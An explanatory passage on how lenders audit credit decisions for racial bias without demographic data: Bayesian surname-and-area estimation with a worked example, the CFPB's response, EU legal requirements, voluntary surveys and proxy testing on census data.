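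American lenders without such data usually estimate race from surnames and addresses. The standard method combines the two with Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and that the share of the country's Black population living in a certain neighbourhood is three times the share of its white population living there. Weighting the surname percentages by neighbourhood gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so a resident with that surname has a 56% chance of being Black. The auditor can then count this person as 0.56 of a Black applicant and 0.44 of a white one, instead of assigning everyone to the likelier group. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, and errors in the estimated probabilities can still make a gap between the groups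 look too large or too small.

Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using such estimates to check their own compliance. It declined, saying the guidance they wanted was too detailed for a regulation, but it did not forbid the practice. In Europe, a company would need a legal basis such as Article 4a or explicit consent before estimating applicants' ethnicity.

A voluntary survey lets a lender avoid guessing which group each applicant belongs to. If 500 people in each of two groups answer, and the lender approves 70% of one group and 50% of the other, an audit can measure the 20-point gap to within about 6 points either way. The people who answer may differ from those who don't, so the lender should compare their incomes and approval rates with everyone else's.

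A builder with no data on customers' groups can still study proxies in public records. Sharma's test, run on Californian census data, identified education as a proxy, and a lender could run the same test on any of its features that the census also records. This would show which features deserve a closer look, but not whether the lender's own model treats any group unfairly.
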